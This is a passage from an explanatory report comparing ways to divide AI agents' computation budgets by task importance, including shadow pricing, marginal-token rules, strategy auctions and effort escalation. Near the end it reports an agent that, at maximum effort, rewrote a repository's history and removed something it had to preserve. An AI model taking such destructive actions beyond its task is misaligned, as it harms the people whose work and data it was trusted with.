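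The advantage also shrinks when a large share of the tasks is important. On a set of 140 database tasks, a third of which were in the highest importance class, ranking by predicted importance reduced weighted loss by only about 3% relative to random choice. When DeepSeek supplied the weights and put most of these tasks in the highest class, the advantage disappeared.

### When difficulty is the better guide

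Hard tasks on SWE-bench Lite were poor candidates for extra computation because many of them were beyond every system tested. All 16 systems failed on 76 of the 300 tasks, and the correlation between a task's difficulty and its gain from extra computation was −0.78. Part of this correlation arises because He and colleagues calculated difficulty and gain from the same systems' results, but it stayed clearly negative after they removed the 76 unsolved tasks.

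On 150 competition mathematics problems from a collection called MATH, by contrast, the premium level raised success from 65% to 82%, and harder problems tended to gain more. It was therefore better to give the extra computation to the hardest problems than to the most important ones. To find out how unequal the stakes must be to reverse this, He and colleagues assigned made-up stakes to the problems, regardless of difficulty. Difficulty was still the better guide when the highest stakes were ten times the lowest, but importance was better by the time they were 30 times the lowest.

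The size of *w*Δ depends most on whichever factor varies more. If weights range from 1 to 100 and gains from 10% to 30%, ranking by weight will be nearly right. If the weights are nearly equal, they are almost useless for ranking, as on a set of database questions where only three of 150 were in the highest class. If the premium level doesn't help, no ranking matters, as on a set of questions about company accounts where the premium model scored 64% and the cheap one 66%.

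A live trial fits this account less well. He and colleagues ran 300 mathematics and accounting questions through a working scheduler, with stakes of $10,000, $1 million or $10 million. Compared with random choice, ranking by difficulty reduced the weighted loss by 32.7%, and ranking by importance reduced it by 18.8%. They say their theory predicts this result for mathematics. But the stakes varied by a factor of 1,000, and their earlier test favoured ranking by importance at that spread. Importance still lost in 16% of those cases, so this single run may be a similar exception.

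### A price for each token

Upgrades are a coarse tool, since a task gets either one attempt or eight. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, divide a budget of tokens more finely, by giving tokens a price. Their method starts from an assumption about how reasoning pays off. Up to some threshold length τ, a question yields nothing. Beyond it, the benefit rises quickly and then falls again as the reasoning drags on:

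benefit of *t* tokens = α(*t* − τ) × exp(−β(*t* − τ)), for *t* above τ

Here α sets how fast the benefit rises and β how soon it fades. The procedure then has four steps:

1. A small model reads each question and predicts its threshold.
2. The program picks a trial price per token and gives each question tokens until the next one would add less than that price.
3. It drops any question whose total benefit is smaller than the total price of its tokens.
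4. It adds up the tokens. If the questions want more than the budget, it raises the price, and if they want less, it lowers it, until demand roughly matches supply.

Suppose α and β are both 0.01 and the penalty is 0.0009 per token. A question with a threshold of 100 tokens gets 180 tokens, which yield a benefit of 0.36 for a total penalty of 0.16. A question with a threshold of 400 tokens would need 480 tokens for the same benefit. The program abandons it because the penalty, 0.43, would exceed the benefit.

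This calculation does not account for what an answer is worth. The objective adds up the benefits, and α and β are the same for every question, so the questions differ only in their predicted length. The method therefore abandons the longest ones first, and it will start with the migration if that is the longest job on the list.

An importance weight *w* can be added to the formula by multiplying a question's α by *w*, which has the same effect as multiplying its benefit by *w*. If the longer question matters twice as much, it gets about 490 tokens, because their benefit of 0.73 now exceeds their penalty of 0.44. Wan and colleagues derive their formula with a separate α for each question but use a single value in practice.

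They tested the method with a small mathematics model on streams of 500 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the budget averaged 256 or 2,048 tokens per question. "Shortest first" keeps the questions with the shortest predicted solutions until the budget is full and drops the rest.

| Lengths of the questions' solutions | Even split, 256 | Shortest first, 256 | Shadow price, 256 | Even split, 2,048 | Shadow price, 2,048 |
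|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3.0 | 14.2 | 14.6 | 21.6 | 22.8 |
| Mostly short | 9.0 | 32.8 | 33.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Mostly long | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 11.4 | 12.8 |
| Short and long, few between | 4.4 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 27.2 | 27.6 |

When tokens are scarce, an even split leaves most questions below their thresholds, and the shadow price does several times better. Almost all of this gain comes from abandoning some questions rather than from the pricing formula, since shortest first scores within half a point of the shadow price in every row. With a larger budget, abandoning questions makes little difference.

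### Where a task's value enters the price

Zhu (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems Should Be Designed as Marginal Token Allocators*, makes the value of the task explicit. The system should spend its next tokens wherever this quantity is largest:

*V* × gain in quality − cost of computing − price of delay × added delay − price of risk × added risk

*V* is what the task is worth, and the possible uses include calling a stronger model, planning, running a tool or checking the result. In Zhu's example, a cheap model has a quality of 0.7 and costs 1, and a stronger one has a quality of 0.9 and costs 5. On a task worth 10, the cheap model leaves 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 and the stronger one leaves 4, so the cheap one is better. On a task worth 100, the cheap model leaves 69 and the stronger one leaves 85, so the stronger one is better. The choice changes at a value of 20, where the extra 0.2 of quality is worth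 the extra 4 in cost.

Risk changes this point. If the cheap model takes a harmful action 5% of the time and the stronger one 1%, and each such action causes a loss of 50, then the stronger model avoids an expected loss of 2. It is now worth using on any task worth more than 10. A company that adopts this rule must avoid counting the same harm twice. If the migration's weight already includes the loss of customer records, the risk term should cover only other damage the agent might do along the way.

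Zhu points out that no part of a typical system has all the numbers. The user knows what the task is worth, the operator knows what computing costs, and the people responsible for safety know what a harmful action would do. The program that picks a model receives only the request and has to estimate the task's value from the wording. A user who learns which wording gets the better model will use it for everything. Zhu proposes offering a cheap model and a stronger one at different prices and letting users choose. If a department pays 1 for the cheap model and 5 for the stronger one from its own budget, it has no reason to pay for the stronger one on a task worth less than 20.

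This is a position paper with no experiments. Zhu describes the rule as single-step and admits that it is poorly suited to long research projects, whose value may emerge only years later. Like other rules that look only one step ahead, it also works poorly for tasks that need a minimum amount of effort.

### Auctions among agents

An auction is another way to set prices without anyone knowing all the numbers. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four versions of Qwen3 compete for each task. They ranged in cost from $0.05 per million tokens for the smallest to $0.36 for the largest. The smallest agent succeeded about 90% as often as the largest on the easiest tasks but only about 21% as often on the hardest, so it makes sense to choose an agent for each task.

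Each agent bids by writing a short plan. The auction estimates cost from the agent's price and the length of its plan, since longer plans tend to lead to longer and less reliable work. It estimates the plan's value from the variety of its wording and the scores out of five that all four agents give it. The bid with the lowest cost minus value wins. Agents cheaper than the winner may then look at winning and losing plans from similar past auctions and submit a better plan. Only the final winner does the task.

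The auction succeeded on 67.3% of search tasks, compared with 63.8% for the largest agent alone, and on 61.1% of coding tasks, compared with 58.4%. It used the largest agent 52% less and reduced cost, measured as the average price of a token, by 35%. A rival method, FrugalGPT, runs agents one after another until a separate model accepts an answer. It cost more than always using the largest agent and succeeded less often, apparently because the separate model assessed long, complicated work poorly.

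"Value" here means the quality of a plan, not the importance of the task. Each task also has its own auction, so tasks never compete with one another. To account for importance, a company would have to multiply the value by the task's weight, because adding the weight to every bid for the migration would raise them all equally and leave the winner unchanged. Suppose one agent bids a cost of 1 and a value of 3, and a stronger one bids a cost of 4 and a value of 5. The score is cost minus value and the lowest wins, so the first agent wins with −2 against −1. If the task is five times as important, the scores become −14 and −21, and the stronger agent wins.

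### Starting low and trying again

All of these rules rely on estimates made before the work begins. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that doesn't need them. The agent first tries a task at its lowest level of reasoning effort. If it fails an outside check, it tries again at the highest level.

They compared this with always using the highest level, on eight models and four benchmarks. The median saving was 25.3% on AIME (a mathematics competition), 41.5% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 15.5% on SWE-Bench Pro (coding tasks). These figures include the cost of both attempts. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, the rule saved money for four models and cost more for the other four.

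Suppose the first attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the second costs *C*. The rule's expected cost is *c* + (1 − *p*)*C*, so it saves money compared with going straight to the second attempt whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*C*. If low effort costs a quarter as much as high effort, it only has to succeed more than a quarter of the time. Switching reasoning off altogether isn't always the cheapest first attempt, because some agents compensate by taking many more steps. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, working without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much as working at low effort.

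The success rate was never lower than at the highest effort level, and it was often higher. For Claude Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench, it rose from 76.1% to 83.0%. Some of this gain comes from having a second try. Agents fail some tasks at high effort that they solve at low effort, but when Sun and colleagues repeated a set of coding tasks four times, this happened about as often as would be expected by chance. Two attempts at high effort might have done as well, at a higher cost.

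Escalation needs no weights because it treats every failure the same way, but it is only as reliable as the check that detects failures. In the migration, if the available tests miss the lost records, the agent will stop after its lowest-effort attempt, even though this task needed the most effort. The rule also assumes that a failed attempt does no lasting harm. The agent can try again if it was working on a copy of the database, but not if it has deleted records from the original.

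More effort doesn't always mean more care, either. Sun and colleagues describe a task in which GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. Its attempt at lower effort passed. At maximum effort, it did more checking, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed something it had to preserve.

Weights can be combined with feedback on failure. He and colleagues set a maximum number of attempts for each task and stopped at the first success. Tasks in the lowest predicted class got at most two attempts and all others up to eight. This gave the same weighted loss as allowing eight attempts on every task, with 20% fewer attempts. However, the lowest class had a weight of zero, so failures there couldn't raise the loss. The saving would be less valuable to a company that cares even a little about such tasks, such as those involving log messages. Nobody could predict the gain from more attempts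 from the problem report, but after a first failed attempt, a model's score for that attempt gave some indication of whether more would succeed.

### What each rule has to know

The weight-swap test applies to rules as well as agents, and the last column of the table gives the results.

| Rule | What it decides | What it must know besides the tasks | Can swapping importance change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
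| Smith's rule | Order of work | Weights and durations | Yes |
| Weight × gain | Which tasks get extra computation | Weights and marginal gains | Yes |
| Weight alone | Which tasks get extra computation | Weights | Yes |
| Shadow price | Tokens for each question | Predicted lengths | No |
| Marginal-token rule | Next use of tokens | Value, gain, cost, delay and risk | Yes |
| Strategy auction | Which agent does a task | Prices and the quality of plans | No |
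| Escalation | Whether to try again | Whether the attempt failed | No |

The three rules with "No" in the last column are value-blind as published. They save a good deal of computation, but they won't prioritise a company's important work unless the company also adds weights.

The table suggests a rough order of preference. A company with reliable tests and enough budget to retry every failure can use escalation without weights. If its budget doesn't cover every retry, it needs weights to decide which failures to retry. If it has no reliable tests, ranking by weight alone is the safest choice, provided that importance varies widely and extra effort improves the results. Estimates of the marginal gain are worth adding only when they are based on better evidence than the ticket's text, such as a first attempt or records of similar jobs.

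### A scheduler outside the agent, or a trained agent

Any of these rules could run in a scheduler outside the agent, or a developer could try to train the agent to divide its effort well. The evidence so far is better for the outside scheduler. The version by He and colleagues needs no retraining and works with any model. It also has access to all the tickets at once, even when each agent works in its own conversation. When priorities change, the company can edit a list of weights.

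Letting agents decide how much effort to spend has worked poorly. When Sun and colleagues let models choose their own effort level after reading the task, the models did no better overall than random choice. The agents in R³-Bench also divided budgets badly, and simple outside rules often helped them. Outside control can also fail, though. Ramp's controllers could hardly tell promising runs from hopeless ones.

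Training has been moving in a useful direction all the same. According to Sun and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3 penalise runs that exceed a token budget for the problem, and the developers of a model called Inkling train it to follow an effort value, with a cost for each token. As described, neither method includes the importance of the task. But it wouldn't take much to add it. Suppose the reward is

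*w* × (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) − *c* × tokens used

Dividing the whole objective by the importance weight *w* doesn't change which behaviour scores best on a task, but it changes the penalty per token from *c* to *c*/*w*. A task that is fifty times as important therefore calls for the same behaviour as an ordinary task with a fiftieth of the token penalty. If a model has learned to work harder when the token penalty is lower, a scheduler can convey a task's importance just by raising the model's effort level.

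Current effort settings are too imprecise for this to work exactly. Hu and Wang suggested, based on simpler problems, that the setting acts as an upper limit. Sun and colleagues found that it acts more like a multiplier, increasing token use even on tasks the model could already solve. So a scheduler can reliably make an agent use more tokens on the migration, but it can't ensure that the extra tokens go into checking the records.

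A trained agent would also need to take its importance weights from the instructions, not its training. Otherwise, an agent that had memorised one company's priorities would apply them to everyone else's work. The skill also might not carry over from one kind of work to another. Wang and Xu used coloured balls to teach a model patience, and that patience did not carry over.

Zhu argues that training doesn't determine which reward to write down, so developers who treat this as just optimisation, and let training find the best division of effort, must still choose a reward that includes the weights. A reward of one point per ticket, for example, would leave them out. A central program that plans everything at once also needs the right weights.

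The strongest reason to involve the agent is that it learns things during the work that the scheduler can't know beforehand. The ticket may describe the database as a disposable copy, but the agent may find in the configuration file that the script points at the real one. The scheduler's weight is then far too low. Unless the agent can report this and have the weight changed, it will continue with the effort meant for a task that hardly mattered.
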